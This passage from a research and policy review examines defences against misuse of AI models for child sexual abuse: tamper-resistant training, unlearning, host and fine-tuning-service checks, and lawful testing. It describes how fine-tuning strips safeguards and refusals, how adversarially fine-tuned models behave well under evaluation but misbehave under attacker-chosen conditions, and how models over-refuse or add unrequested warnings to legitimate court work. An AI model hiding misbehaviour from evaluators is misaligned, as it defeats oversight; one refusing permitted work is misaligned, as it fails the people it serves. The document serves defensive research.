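If α is 0.5, a model with a loss of 0.2 before the attack and 3.0 after it would score 1.6, while one with losses of 0.4 and 1.0 would score 0.7. Training favours the second model, which is slightly less reliable on release but much safer after an attack. Setting α to 1 would ignore the loss before the attack, and in the experiments this sometimes produced a model that wrote incoherently.

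Earlier methods simulated only short attacks, because they computed a new one for every defensive step and long attacks took too much compute. PATCHER simulates longer attacks and reuses each δ for up to a thousand defensive steps. The paper's mathematical analysis supports both choices. Its upper limit on the error in the defender's training signal grows with the difference in length between the simulated and real attacks, and reusing δ adds a much smaller term. In practice, longer simulated attacks helped up to about 300 steps and gave diminishing returns after that.

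The researchers then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them for 2,000 steps on harmful examples from three sources. The table shows how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave harmful answers to a standard set of 250 requests.

| Source of the attacker's examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same collection the defence had trained against | 56.0% | 18.2% |
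| A second collection | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The defence cut harmful answers by about two-thirds in the first row but hardly helped in the last. The last row is the better guide to the worst case, because a real attacker chooses the examples. Protection also weakened as the attacker's collection of examples grew. The researchers attribute this to larger collections pushing the weights along more varied paths, some of which avoid the directions the defence covered.

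PATCHER is still an advance on earlier methods. Models trained with an earlier method designed to resist tampering gave more harmful answers than models with ordinary safety training in all three tests. Training with PATCHER took 1.5 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, which a large developer could easily manage. The main experiments used a small model, with further tests on models of up to eight billion parameters. None of the published results separates sexual content about children from other kinds of harm.

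### Models designed to fail when misused

Some researchers want to build models that harmful fine-tuning would ruin, not just fail to change. These are sometimes called self-destructing models. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to image generation in *GIFT*.

An image model of this kind makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it little by little. In ordinary training, it learns to predict the noise in a picture. GIFT alternates between training the model this way on harmless pictures, so that its prediction errors stay small, and training it on unwanted pictures with the goal reversed, so that the errors grow. It also pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted pictures towards random noise. Otherwise, the model might stop producing the unwanted concept but keep an internal record of it, which an attacker could use to bring it back.

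The team tested GIFT on objects, painting styles and adult images. A model with a painter's style erased, but no further protection, relearned the style within about 100 steps of fine-tuning. The GIFT model produced nothing in that style until about step 600. After that it could produce something close to the training pictures but couldn't apply the style to a new subject. With adult images, it still produced noise or failed pictures at 2,500 steps. A rival method also blocked the adult images, but it damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects.

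These results are promising, but Abdalla and colleagues tested their own defence, used only 40 adult images in total and showed the results mostly through sample pictures. They acknowledge that the method needs a representative collection of the unwanted material and covers one concept at a time, and that better attacks might defeat it. It may also reduce the quality of safe images that resemble unsafe ones, which would be a serious problem for a model that has to draw children at the beach but not children being abused.

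The most important limitation here is that a defence may cover only one concept. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 unsolved problems, including how to stop somebody from fine-tuning a model on several related concepts together, which it describes as largely unexplored. A model might resist learning adult content but still be vulnerable to an attack that used several related concepts to teach it the forbidden combination.

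### Erasing what a model has learned

Developers may discover abuse material in a training set after the model is finished. The surest remedy is to delete the material and retrain from scratch, but that would cost far too much for a large model. Unlearning, which researchers working on images often call concept erasure, is meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing weights.

Removing an ability from a trained model often works as long as nobody changes the model further, but most methods seem to suppress the ability without destroying it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes unlearning techniques as obscuring hazardous knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from earlier research by Jain and others, in which fine-tuning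 usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more training can remove the wrapper. This would also explain why filtering the training data lasts longer, since a filtered model has no underlying ability to recover.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally restore erased concepts. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows an erased painting style reappearing after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures. Related concepts that remain in the model can help the erased one return. A business that adapts a cleaned model to draw furniture could therefore unknowingly restore something its developer had removed. The paper proposes a hardening step that can be applied after any erasure method and that blocks the weight changes most likely to revive the concept.

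*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) proposes SHACE, a method that identifies which parts of an image model stay stable during typical fine-tuning, then erases concepts by changing only the other parts. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the recovery of erased concepts under several kinds of fine-tuning, and the models still produced other images normally. The reduction helps against accidental recovery, but a determined offender can keep fine-tuning the model.

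Kale and colleagues set a stricter standard for abuse material, exact unlearning, which would guarantee that the images had no remaining effect on the model's output. Present methods can make this only probable. The reasons for the stricter standard are moral as well as practical, because a survivor may reasonably object to a model that still draws on a record of her abuse, even if it rarely shows.

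### Stand-ins for the material itself

All these defences share a problem with data. PATCHER needs harmful examples to simulate an attack, and GIFT needs pictures of whatever it is supposed to block. Kale and colleagues point out that many methods for resisting harmful fine-tuning require training on the very task they are meant to obstruct. Researchers can't do that with abuse material, because possessing it or deliberately generating it is a crime in most countries. Exposure can also cause lasting psychological harm, so legal permission alone wouldn't make the work safe.

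The researchers test their defences on substitutes instead. Creţu and colleagues chose children in glasses and a cartoon creature, Abdalla and colleagues chose painters and lawful adult images, and O'Brien and colleagues chose biology questions. PATCHER's developers used public collections of harmful requests and answers. Each substitute resembles the real problem in some respect, but a defence might work on the substitute and fail on the real problem.

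Creţu and colleagues openly acknowledge the limits of using glasses as a stand-in for nudity. They chose glasses because, like nudity, they change how recognisable a person is and how old they look. But nearly all the images showed faces, and the people in them were dressed. Abuse material can show bodies without faces, and it is more complex than a picture of a child in glasses. If a defence fails on the simpler combination, there is good reason to be pessimistic about it, but a defence that succeeds might still fail on actual abuse material, which the researchers cannot lawfully use to test it.

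Kale and colleagues ask for methods of obstructing harmful fine-tuning that don't require access to harmful material. One possible defence is to stop a model from combining particular concepts. Researchers could teach a model two harmless concepts, block it from combining them, and test whether the block survives fine-tuning. If the same technique worked for many unrelated pairs, they would have more reason to expect it to work for the harmful combination they can't test. As far as these studies report, nobody has yet demonstrated this for an open model.

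Research on text models lacks even a stand-in as good as the child wearing glasses. Collections of harmful requests mostly contain things a model should obviously refuse, whereas a grooming message may look innocent. Conversations in which a fraudster gains an adult's trust to take their money would be a closer match. Like grooming, these combine friendliness and persuasion, which a model must remain capable of, with a purpose it should reject. Researchers could study them with consenting adults or invented characters.

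### What would show that a defence works

No test can prove that a model will never produce a given kind of image, because nobody can try every prompt and every way of changing the weights. Creţu and colleagues propose asking how long an attacker would need. In their terms, a model is secure against a particular attack if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* ≥ *t*ₘₐₓ.

Here *t*₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, *t*₂ is the time needed to make and check one image, and *Q* is the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success. The developer chooses *t*ₘₐₓ, which might be 20 years. Filtering out children fails badly by this standard, because 12 attempts on an unadapted model take two minutes if each image takes ten seconds.

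The developer of a closed model can aim to make *Q* enormous. Someone with an open model can lower *Q* by adapting it, so the protection has to come from *t*₁. Creţu and colleagues argue that adapting the model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Current methods take less than an hour, which is far short of that.

The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. A defence that withstands ten times as many steps may add only one night of computing. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A convincing test would record the money, time and skill an attacker needed, including the work of collecting examples.

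It would also need attackers who had no part in building the defence. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests for language models under many kinds of modification, and it warns that developers often assess safety only on the original model. A fixed set of tests makes defences easier to compare, but developers can learn to pass it. Independent teams should therefore add attacks that the developer hasn't seen, using examples from new sources, because PATCHER lost most of its effect on such examples.

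A successful test would start with a developer releasing a model that can draw or write about both halves of several forbidden combinations, all of them lawful stand-ins. Outside teams would spend months trying to teach it the combinations and find that each one costs nearly as much as training a new model. A hospital or a games studio would still be able to fine-tune the model for its own work as easily as an unprotected one. If the defence held for combinations its inventors had never trained against, there would be a strong case for requiring it in new releases. If it held only for the ones they had prepared for, a developer could fairly claim to have delayed some offenders, but shouldn't treat the model as safe to release on that ground.

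## Controls on release, fine-tuning services, model hosts and deployments

No current training method reliably survives determined fine-tuning, so much of the protection has to come from the companies that handle a model on its way to users. The developer decides who gets the weights and on what terms. A fine-tuning service can refuse to train on a customer's data, a model host can refuse or delete an upload, and a business that runs the model can filter its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights and trains them at home avoids all these companies except the developer.

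In April 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI, a company that hosts image models and a film-effects company agreed to the Safety by Design principles, which Thorn promoted with All Tech Is Human. A maker of image-generation software joined in July. They promised to keep abuse material out of training data, test models before release, host models responsibly, remove abusive models from their platforms and publish their progress. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the results for the year to April 2025. The companies reported these results themselves, and Thorn didn't audit them.

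### Release

With staged access, a developer first gives a model to its own staff or chosen testers, then to customers through a service it controls, and publishes the weights last. The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, a wider group then got access through Z.AI's service, and Z.AI published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete.

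A developer that releases a model in stages can learn about misuse early and still change the model. Mistral AI usually gives a new model to 5% of the users of its cloud service, watches how it performs and then extends it to everyone. But a developer can monitor only people willing to use such a service, and an offender who avoids it can wait for the weights to be released.

Z.AI describes its staged release in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 and written with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sorts models into three zones. Under the framework, developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model, should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or open it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. They should choose the zone by considering where people will use the model, who might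 misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society could absorb the harm. They should also assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights, rather than the model as released.

That last rule would suit child safety well, because offenders can download models whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Concordia AI and Z.AI also recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training data, design or release method.

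However, the framework covers only models near the frontier of capability. Its red lines concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but not child sexual abuse. For models well below the frontier, Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance. A developer of a small model could therefore follow the framework in full without testing whether the model helps with grooming.

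Developers can also restrict how a model is used through its licence terms. Meta's policy for its open models forbids users to exploit children or to create or share exploitative content, and requires them to report abuse material. Such terms give a developer grounds to withdraw permission from a known business, but no way to stop someone who works offline. People who upload modified versions of a model also don't reliably carry over the original's terms.

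A developer can also publish a child-safety section in the model card, the document that describes how it made and tested a model. The section should explain what the developer did to prevent sexual misuse, to help businesses choose between models and give outside researchers a claim to check. Anthropic told Thorn that it had added one, while Mistral AI had not and said it was waiting for the final details of the EU AI Act. The image-model host hadn't added one to its model upload form.

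The host's reason is understandable, as it worried that publicly stating which models lack safeguards would guide offenders towards them. An earlier report on the same programme, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), suggested that instead of publishing the answers, the host could use them to decide whether to accept a model. It could refuse a model if the answers were vague or looked false. This would mostly catch careless uploaders, because someone who had trained a model on abuse material would lie.

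### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service can intervene at more points than any other company in this chain, because it knows something about the customer, receives the training examples, holds the finished model and handles every later conversation with it. OpenAI and Microsoft have both published descriptions of their checks.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and other models that are now old, describes an automatic check of the training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before fine-tuning begins. If the harmful content exceeds a set severity, the training job fails and the customer learns which categories caused it. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and withholds it if it produces too much content in the same four categories. Customers can't change the thresholds.

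None of the four categories is specific to children. A check for sexual content should catch a sexually explicit story about child abuse, but it would treat the story like adult erotica. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the programme's first year, warns that general adult-content filters can miss signals specific to child abuse. These filters are even less likely to catch friendly, non-sexual messages from an adult to a child.

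OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including sexual content involving anyone under 18. If too many test answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Because sexual content involving minors has its own category, a model for sexual fiction about adults and one for sexual fiction about minors can get different results.

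A test of this kind can miss a model that misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives an abusive answer to one relevant prompt in 100, and the provider tries 100 such prompts. The chance that every answer is harmless is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The model would pass more than a third of the time even if the provider tolerated no failures, and more often if it tolerated a few. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the number of prompts or the threshold. Deliberate concealment is even harder to detect. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's training data can look innocuous, and that the finished model can behave well when evaluated but misbehave under conditions that only the attacker knows.

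The provider may still catch such a model when the customer uses it, because the prompts and answers pass through the provider's computers. OpenAI warns in *Safety checks* that a customer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI also told Thorn that it has technology to recognise banned users who open new accounts. The image-software company compares payment cards for the same purpose. These checks don't identify first-time offenders, but they make it harder to keep trying.

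Fine-tuning services can also report the abusive material they find. OpenAI (2025) has committed to reporting any attempt to upload sexual abuse or exploitation material involving children. It is less clear whether companies would report written examples. Thorn's programme defines CSAM as visual material and puts grooming messages in the wider category of exploitation material, so a company that reports only CSAM could refuse an abusive text file without reporting it. OpenAI says it has a separate tool to find text-based crimes that may warrant a report to NCMEC. Microsoft's description of its fine-tuning checks does not mention reporting. Microsoft tells customers to correct the data and resubmit it, and says the service keeps only the final verdict on whether they can deploy the model. This protects the privacy of customers such as hospitals and law firms, but leaves investigators little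 evidence.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it told developers that organisations new to the service could no longer start training jobs. A customer who quoted the company's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wrote that existing active customers have until 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. The closure removes one way of stripping safeguards from a closed model. It may also send some lawful customers to open-weight models, as Gomes predicts will happen when supervised alternatives disappear.

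### Model hosts

A model host usually receives a finished model file without the examples used to train it. The host has to judge the model from its description, user reports and whatever tests it can run.

The image-model host in Thorn's programme gives the most detailed account of how this works. Its rules ban models intended to generate sexual depictions of children, and all photorealistic depictions of minors. Software and human moderators check each model's tags, filenames and sample images for signs of a child. Users can report a model, but they must supply evidence that the model itself made the offending content. This requirement protects people from malicious complaints, but the evidence may be material that an ordinary user should not create or keep.

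By April 2025 the host had removed 282 models because they could produce abuse or exploitation material, and had allowed 15 back after modifying them. It separately counted 258 models optimised to make AI-generated CSAM. Some models may appear in both counts.

According to Portnoff's 2024 report, the host blocked new uploads of a model it had banned but didn't look for copies already on the site. By the host's own account, its controls had improved a year later. It searched for those copies daily, had started checking the images made by models that it ran on its own computers, and had extended a ban on tools that "nudify" real people to cover such tools in any context.

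But the host still wasn't testing new models before publishing them. In 2024 it hoped to have a trial system later that year, and in 2025 it expected to launch one later that year. It blamed a shortage of hardware and the lack of automated tools for assessing models. Such testing also raises legal problems, but a host might avoid them by inspecting an adapter without generating any output. Until a host can either test models or inspect them this way, it learns about most abusive models after people have had a chance to download them.

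Removal also works best on models that the host runs itself. The host adds a small component to some of these, trained to suppress particular concepts, and doesn't offer certain models for download. In 2024 Portnoff criticised the host for leaving this component out of the downloadable models. A year later the host had used it on one series of models and was testing it on the rest of an older family known to be able to produce abuse images. But once a model was downloaded, the component would run on the user's own machine, and the user could try to remove it.

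### Why a list of known models misses altered copies

When a host bans a model, it can record the file's hash, or digital fingerprint, to block later uploads of the same file. Identical copies have the same hash, so the host can recognise a banned model without running it. Thorn keeps a shared list of hashes for models it has verified as optimised for making AI-generated CSAM, so companies that use the list don't have to investigate those models themselves.

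This kind of matching is weak because it has to be exact. By design, the usual hash functions give an unrelated result if any part of a file changes, however slightly. An adapter with 65,536 numbers would get a new hash if one of them changed in its last decimal place, although nobody could see the difference in what it produced. Hosts can match slightly altered photographs with programs that compare what pictures look like, but they have no equally simple way to tell that two sets of parameters do the same thing.

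Researchers are working on ways to infer which base model a variant comes from, and on watermarks in the weights that survive some changes. Concordia AI and Z.AI say that people can defeat both with some effort. Identifying the base model also wouldn't show whether a variant is abusive, since an abusive variant and thousands of lawful ones may share the same base.

Exact matching is still useful. The image-model host stopped 380 attempts to upload a model optimised for making abuse images, which suggests that many uploaders don't bother to alter their files or don't know they need to. The image-software company, which used Thorn's list, found no matches on its hosted service. Perhaps nobody tried to upload an abusive model there, or those who did used versions that weren't on the list.

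### Search, and models that move elsewhere

A host can make abusive models harder to find by hiding them from its search results, and search engines can leave out the pages that offer them. Thorn calls hosting and search "untapped chokepoints". In its summary of the first year, published in October 2025, Thorn found that neither model hosts nor search engines consistently assessed or removed abusive tools. In 2024, the image-model host's search page showed no warning to someone who searched for child abuse terms.

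Companies have done more to block abuse images than to block the models that generate them. Google removed more than a million web addresses from its search results in 2024 because they led to abuse material. OpenAI uses the Internet Watch Foundation's list of such addresses in ChatGPT's search function and keeps its own list of blocked "nudifying" sites. A model's download page may show nothing illegal, so a list built from confirmed images can miss it. Search limits also don't stop offenders from sending each other direct links.

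When a host tightens its rules, the models it bans may move to other hosts. Kamachee and colleagues found thousands of banned models on a second host soon after the first had prohibited them, and commercial hosts' rules don't apply to dark-web forums. Even so, Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote in November 2026 that once weights are public, checks on users have to shift to the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them, which they call the main remaining levers.

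Text adapters need different checks from the ones the image-model host describes. That host's software looks for children in sample pictures, which a language model may not come with. Anyone hosting text models would have to rely on the model's description, users' reports or a test of the model's answers.

### Deployments

A business that runs a model for other people can use classifiers to check users' messages, the model's answers or both. Anthropic checks both, and says its safety classifier detects written exploitation material. The company also finds known abuse images in uploads by hash matching, and it responds with warnings, changes to the prompt, account restrictions and, in serious cases, bans. Mistral AI checked inputs to its cloud service but had not yet introduced output checks for abuse material by April 2025.

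Output checks catch abuse that starts from an innocent-looking request. Input checks can catch abusive requests that the model refuses, which may still justify closing the user's account. Neither works well on a single message whose meaning depends on the rest of the conversation, so the image-model host also considers a user's earlier prompts. To detect grooming, a service would need to do the same over a much longer exchange.

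When abusive images are rare, a classifier can flag far more harmless images than abusive ones. The host put the accuracy of its in-house output detectors at 75 to 80%. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time for both abusive and harmless images, and that 10 images in 10,000 are abusive. It would catch 8 of the 10, but it would also flag about 2,000 harmless images. Human reviewers would have to check about 250 flagged images to find each abusive one. Both the host and OpenAI send flagged images to human reviewers.

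Instead of building these tools, small businesses can use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard 4, an open classifier from Meta that checks text and images against a standard list of hazards, including child sexual exploitation. Concordia AI and Z.AI consider such tools useful for preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated users, although anyone who holds the weights can switch them off. A business that wants to attract users banned elsewhere has a strong incentive to do so.

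A cloud company has some power over a business that rents its computers. Google's cloud terms forbid customers to use its services for child sexual exploitation or abuse, so Google can act on a breach once it learns of one. The cloud company can check each message if the customer uses a model that the company runs. But if the customer rents a bare machine and installs a downloaded model, the messages needn't pass through any of the company's classifiers, and the company may not learn of a breach until someone complains.

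These controls don't reach a copy on a private computer, because no other company receives the training examples, the finished file or the conversations. The image-software company's hosted service and free program, for example, both block the models on Thorn's list and direct anyone who tries to use them for abuse to a website offering help. But the company collects no data from the free program, so it can't tell whether the block ever works there, and users can change the program's open code.

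### One adaptation by three routes

Someone with a collection of written sexual scenes about children may want a language model that will produce more. They could send the collection to a fine-tuning service, share an adapter through a public host, or do everything on a private computer.

| Control | Fine-tuning service | Public host | Private computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check on the training examples | Before training starts | None, because the host receives only the result | None |
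| Test of the finished model | Before the customer can use it | Possible before publication, but hosts don't do it consistently | None |
| Match against known abusive models | Seldom needed, because the provider supplies the base model | Stops exact copies | Only if the software includes it, and the user can remove it |
| Check on conversations | Throughout use | None after download | None |
| Action against the account | Ban, and possibly a report | Ban, and possibly a report | No account |
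| Withdrawal | The provider can delete the model | The host can stop new downloads | None |

The fine-tuning service would probably refuse this collection, since the scenes are explicit. If it didn't, it could still catch the problem by testing the finished model or, later, by monitoring its use. An offender who wanted help with grooming would be harder to stop, because the examples might be friendly messages with nothing sexual in them. The checks on the data and the finished model could then both find nothing wrong, and the service would have to detect the misuse from how the customer used the model.

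A public model host can limit the spread of a harmful adapter but can't prevent its creation, because the person would first have to train it somewhere else. A moderator can reject the adapter on sight if the uploader describes it openly. Otherwise, the host may not find it until a user complains, and everyone who downloaded it before then keeps it. Limiting the spread still matters, because most people who would use such an adapter couldn't or wouldn't make their own.

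None of the companies can intervene on the private computer. Only the developer could have acted earlier, when it trained the model and decided to publish it. The police may find the model later if something else leads them to its owner.

### What the companies' figures can't show

The signatories to the Safety by Design principles could answer Thorn's survey or point to reports they had already published, and many of them counted different things. Some of the results follow.

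| Company | What it counted | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Abuse material in users' inputs | 859, all reported to NCMEC |
| Google | Apparent abuse material uploaded with prompts in 2024 | More than 600 |
| Mistral AI | Abuse material in users' inputs | 0 |
| Image-model host | Prompts seeking exploitation material | 338,292 |
| Image-model host | Generated abuse images or videos it confirmed | 191, all reported to NCMEC |
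| Image-software company | Prompts seeking exploitation material | 3,302, with the same number of reports to NCMEC |

The last two companies treated similar events very differently. The software company filed as many reports as it found abusive prompts. The host reported only material that a reviewer had confirmed, which comes to one report for every 1,771 prompts. Its low number of confirmed images could mean that it blocked nearly everything in time or that its detectors missed a lot.

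Mistral AI's figure of zero is just as ambiguous. The company had stopped using Thorn's service for matching known images and relied on its own detectors, whose performance it chose not to disclose. It was also still auditing its text, so it couldn't say how many abusive prompts it had received.

Thorn compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed, so companies that told Thorn more can also look worse. For release, hosting and deployment, Portnoff and Simpson therefore list gaps at Mistral AI and the smaller firms but none at Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. This doesn't mean that these four had kept all their promises.

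In its summary, Thorn cites hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of removed models as evidence that safety by design works when companies take it seriously. The figures show that the controls stop many individual attempts, but not whether the people who made them gave up, rephrased the request or switched to an open model at home.

### Data that would show an effect

Hosts could start by counting downloads. Removing an abusive model after 10 downloads prevents far more harm than removing it after 10,000, but both count as one removal. For each abusive model, a host could publish how long the model stayed up, how many times it was downloaded in that time and whether an altered copy appeared later. If the host's controls improved, the typical number of downloads before removal should fall towards zero.

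Fine-tuning services could publish how many jobs they refused for sexual content involving children, how many of those refusals were mistakes, and how many models passed the checks but later proved abusive in use. The last number is the most informative because only it counts what the checks missed. Independent testers could look for further gaps by submitting lawful stand-ins for abusive training data, such as conversations in which a fraudster wins an adult's trust, without warning the staff who run the checks.

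A control at one company may displace abusive models to others, so measuring its effect requires data from those companies too. Hosts could agree to start checking new uploads at different, randomly chosen times. If abusive models became less common on the first host and no more common on the others, the check would have reduced the supply. An increase elsewhere of about the same size as the first host's decrease would mean that the models had only moved.

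Investigators could use seized computers to find out where offenders got their models, which is the most important question about private use. They could record whether each adapted model came from a public host, a closed forum or the owner's own training, and whether the host had banned it by then. If most came from public hosts, earlier checks on uploads could prevent a good deal of abuse that nobody can monitor once the file is on someone's machine. If most came from closed forums or training at home, stricter hosts would make little difference to the offenders the police are catching.

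## Testing models for material that is illegal to produce

Developers normally test whether a model will give harmful help, such as hacking or weapons advice, by sending it many requests and counting how often it complies. If a model produces CSAM during such a test, the tester has committed a crime in many countries. Someone also has to review the results, and *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the psychological burden this puts on reviewers, even for less disturbing material. A developer may therefore release a model without knowing how readily it makes abuse images, and a host can't check a suspicious adapter by trying it out.

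### The law on testing in Britain and the United States

The UK's new offence of possessing a CSA image-generator would also apply to a laboratory that kept one to study. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, describes a "technology testing defence" meant to solve this problem. The Secretary of State may permit "relevant organisations" to possess image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as preventing future crime by testing what models can do. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences.

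The factsheet, dated 11 May 2026, doesn't define "relevant organisation" or name any, and it gives no date for the defence to come into force. A company can't rely on the defence until the Secretary of State has given permission.

The factsheet mentions possessing generators, but a tester who runs one also makes images, which someone then has to store, review and destroy. Permission that covered only possession would let a laboratory inspect the generator's file but not run it, which is the usual way to test it. The defence also offers little protection to people who test language models, because the offence concerns images.

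Suriyakumar and colleagues write that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, regardless of intent or success. A tester could therefore break the law even if the model refused every request. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention no American counterpart to the British defence.

A study by researchers from MIT, Boston University and Thorn shows how to work within this rule. The team did not make abuse material, or train or hold any model specialised in producing it. Authorised organisations, unnamed in the study, kept the abusive adapters throughout.

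### Testing for help with grooming and exploitation

One lawful way to test a language model is to leave out abusive content and look at the conversations that may come before abuse. *CAREBench*, which Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues at Handshake AI published in June 2026, does this with 500 prompts in 12 categories, none of which asks for sexual content about children. Handshake AI also tested how Inkling treats vulnerable users.

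Four of the categories concern children who use a chatbot themselves:

- treating the chatbot as a person
- depending on it emotionally
- using it as a therapist
- talking to it while seriously mentally ill.

The other eight categories concern people who want to harm a child. Two cover grooming, and the rest cover sexual extortion, impersonation, surveillance, fraud, malicious software and social manipulation. A clinical psychologist and a practitioner from a child advocacy centre reviewed prompts in the categories they knew about.

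Three language models then score each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (illegal, or of direct help in harming a child). The final score is a weighted average:

*s* = 0.70 × Claude Opus 4.6 + 0.25 × GPT-5.4 + 0.05 × Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An answer fails if its score, *s*, is 1.7 or more. If Claude Opus 4.6 gives 2 and the others give 1, the score is 1.40 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.70, so the answer fails. If Claude Opus 4.6 gives 1, GPT-5.4 usually has to give at least 4 for the answer to fail. The researchers set the threshold low to catch answers that decline a request and then help with it anyway.

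The test covered seven leading models of the time, and each result is the average of three runs. Claude Fable 5 failed least often, on 2.3% of the prompts, and GPT-5.4 most often, on 58.0%. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking each failed on more than 30%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed less often than most, and GPT-5.5 failed much less often than GPT-5.4.

These overall rates combine very different dangers. Claude Fable 5 failed almost none of the prompts in several categories about harming others, but it failed 26% of those in which a child used it as a therapist. GPT-5.5 failed 47% of the prompts in one of the two grooming categories. A developer who wants to know whether a model would help a groomer needs separate figures for each category.

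All three judges are also among the models tested, and the most heavily weighted one comes from the same company as the model with the best result. Judges may favour answers that resemble their own. However, the researchers chose the weights to match human ratings, and the judges agreed with parents (0.55) about as well as parents agreed with one another (0.52), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This bias could change the order of models with similar results, but it's unlikely to explain a gap between 2.3% and 58.0%.

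Another limit of CAREBench is that language models wrote its prompts, which were not taken from real conversations. Each test is also a single message in English, whereas grooming builds up over many messages. The results cover models only as their developers supplied them. But Handshake AI published the prompts and the code, so researchers could run the test on an open-weight model before and after removing its refusals. That would give the first public figures on how much removing refusals increases a model's help with grooming.

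### Measuring usefulness with court decisions

Counting refusals is a poor way to measure the danger of an open-weight model, because someone can remove the refusals. The count also ignores the quality of the answers. Suppose one model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and gives useful help with the other 40, while a second refuses none but gives useful help with only 10. The first model helps an offender four times as often, even though its refusal count makes it look safer.

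Before they released Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues tested whether it refused illegitimate requests and tried to measure directly how much its answers would help an offender. The requests imitated two plainly illegitimate uses of a language model in sexual abuse and were based on published decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Because these decisions describe clear cases of illegal abuse, testers who use them don't have to invent crimes or argue over whether a request has an innocent purpose.

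The team tested the model by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Testers held several conversations with the ordinary version of the model while pretending to have a harmless interest. They also tested a version without refusals. The results went to the people deciding whether to release the model, and a serious enough finding could have stopped the release.

Xu and colleagues found the modified version no more helpful than modified models already available, but outsiders can't check how they reached that judgement. They keep the criteria secret because a detailed description of a useful answer would help an offender, though they offer the full review on request. They also gave three outside organisations early access to look for cybersecurity, weapons and general risks, but none had access specifically to look for child abuse risks. An independent child-protection body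 could repeat the test and publish the scores without the criteria.

### Refusals that obstruct legitimate work

Xu and colleagues credit the court-decision method to *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, June 2026), which is mainly about the opposite problem, models that refuse legitimate work. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. In criminal cases, the models sometimes refuse to process a ruling because it describes abuse, or add a warning that isn't in the original.

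Wuhrmann and colleagues chose 100 of the most severe passages from more than 15,000 criminal rulings. They classed 89 as sexual content or content about minors. They used each passage in four languages and 13 combinations of task and language, which made 5,200 prompts. They sent each prompt three times to five open-weight models.

gpt-oss-20b refused most often, declining 14.7% of the summaries and 7.0% of the translations. An earlier version of Apertus almost never refused but added warnings to 10.5% of its summaries and 8.1% of its translations. Another model added warnings to 26.5% of its translations. A count of refusals would have missed these warnings, which court staff may see as attempts to influence their judgement.

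The results also depended on language and chance. One model refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German. About 27% of the variation came from randomness in the models' answers, because a model might refuse a request once and accept it the next time. A safety test that sends each prompt once, in English only, could therefore give misleading results for both harmful and legitimate requests.

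These rates apply to unusually severe passages, not to the court's everyday work. Language models did the scoring, and the researchers didn't check their scores against human ratings. The three judge models did agree almost perfectly with one another, at least on refusals.

CAREBench can't detect whether a model refuses harmless requests. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues scored a hypothetical model that answered every prompt with the same one-line refusal, it passed 99.9% of the time. They intend developers to use CAREBench alongside other tests, some of which can detect the problem. For example, Xu and colleagues gave Apertus 1.5 a standard set of requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless. During the later stages of training, the share it refused rose from 3.6% to 81.5% for the smaller model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the larger one. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, so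 the true rate of mistakes is lower, but the increase is still large.

Child-protection workers, police officers and survivors' lawyers, like the court, need to work with descriptions of abuse. If a safe model keeps refusing them, they have a reason to choose one with weaker safeguards. Developers could publish the rates of harmful help and mistaken refusals together, because a model can improve on one by getting worse on the other.

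### Identifying abusive adapters without making an image

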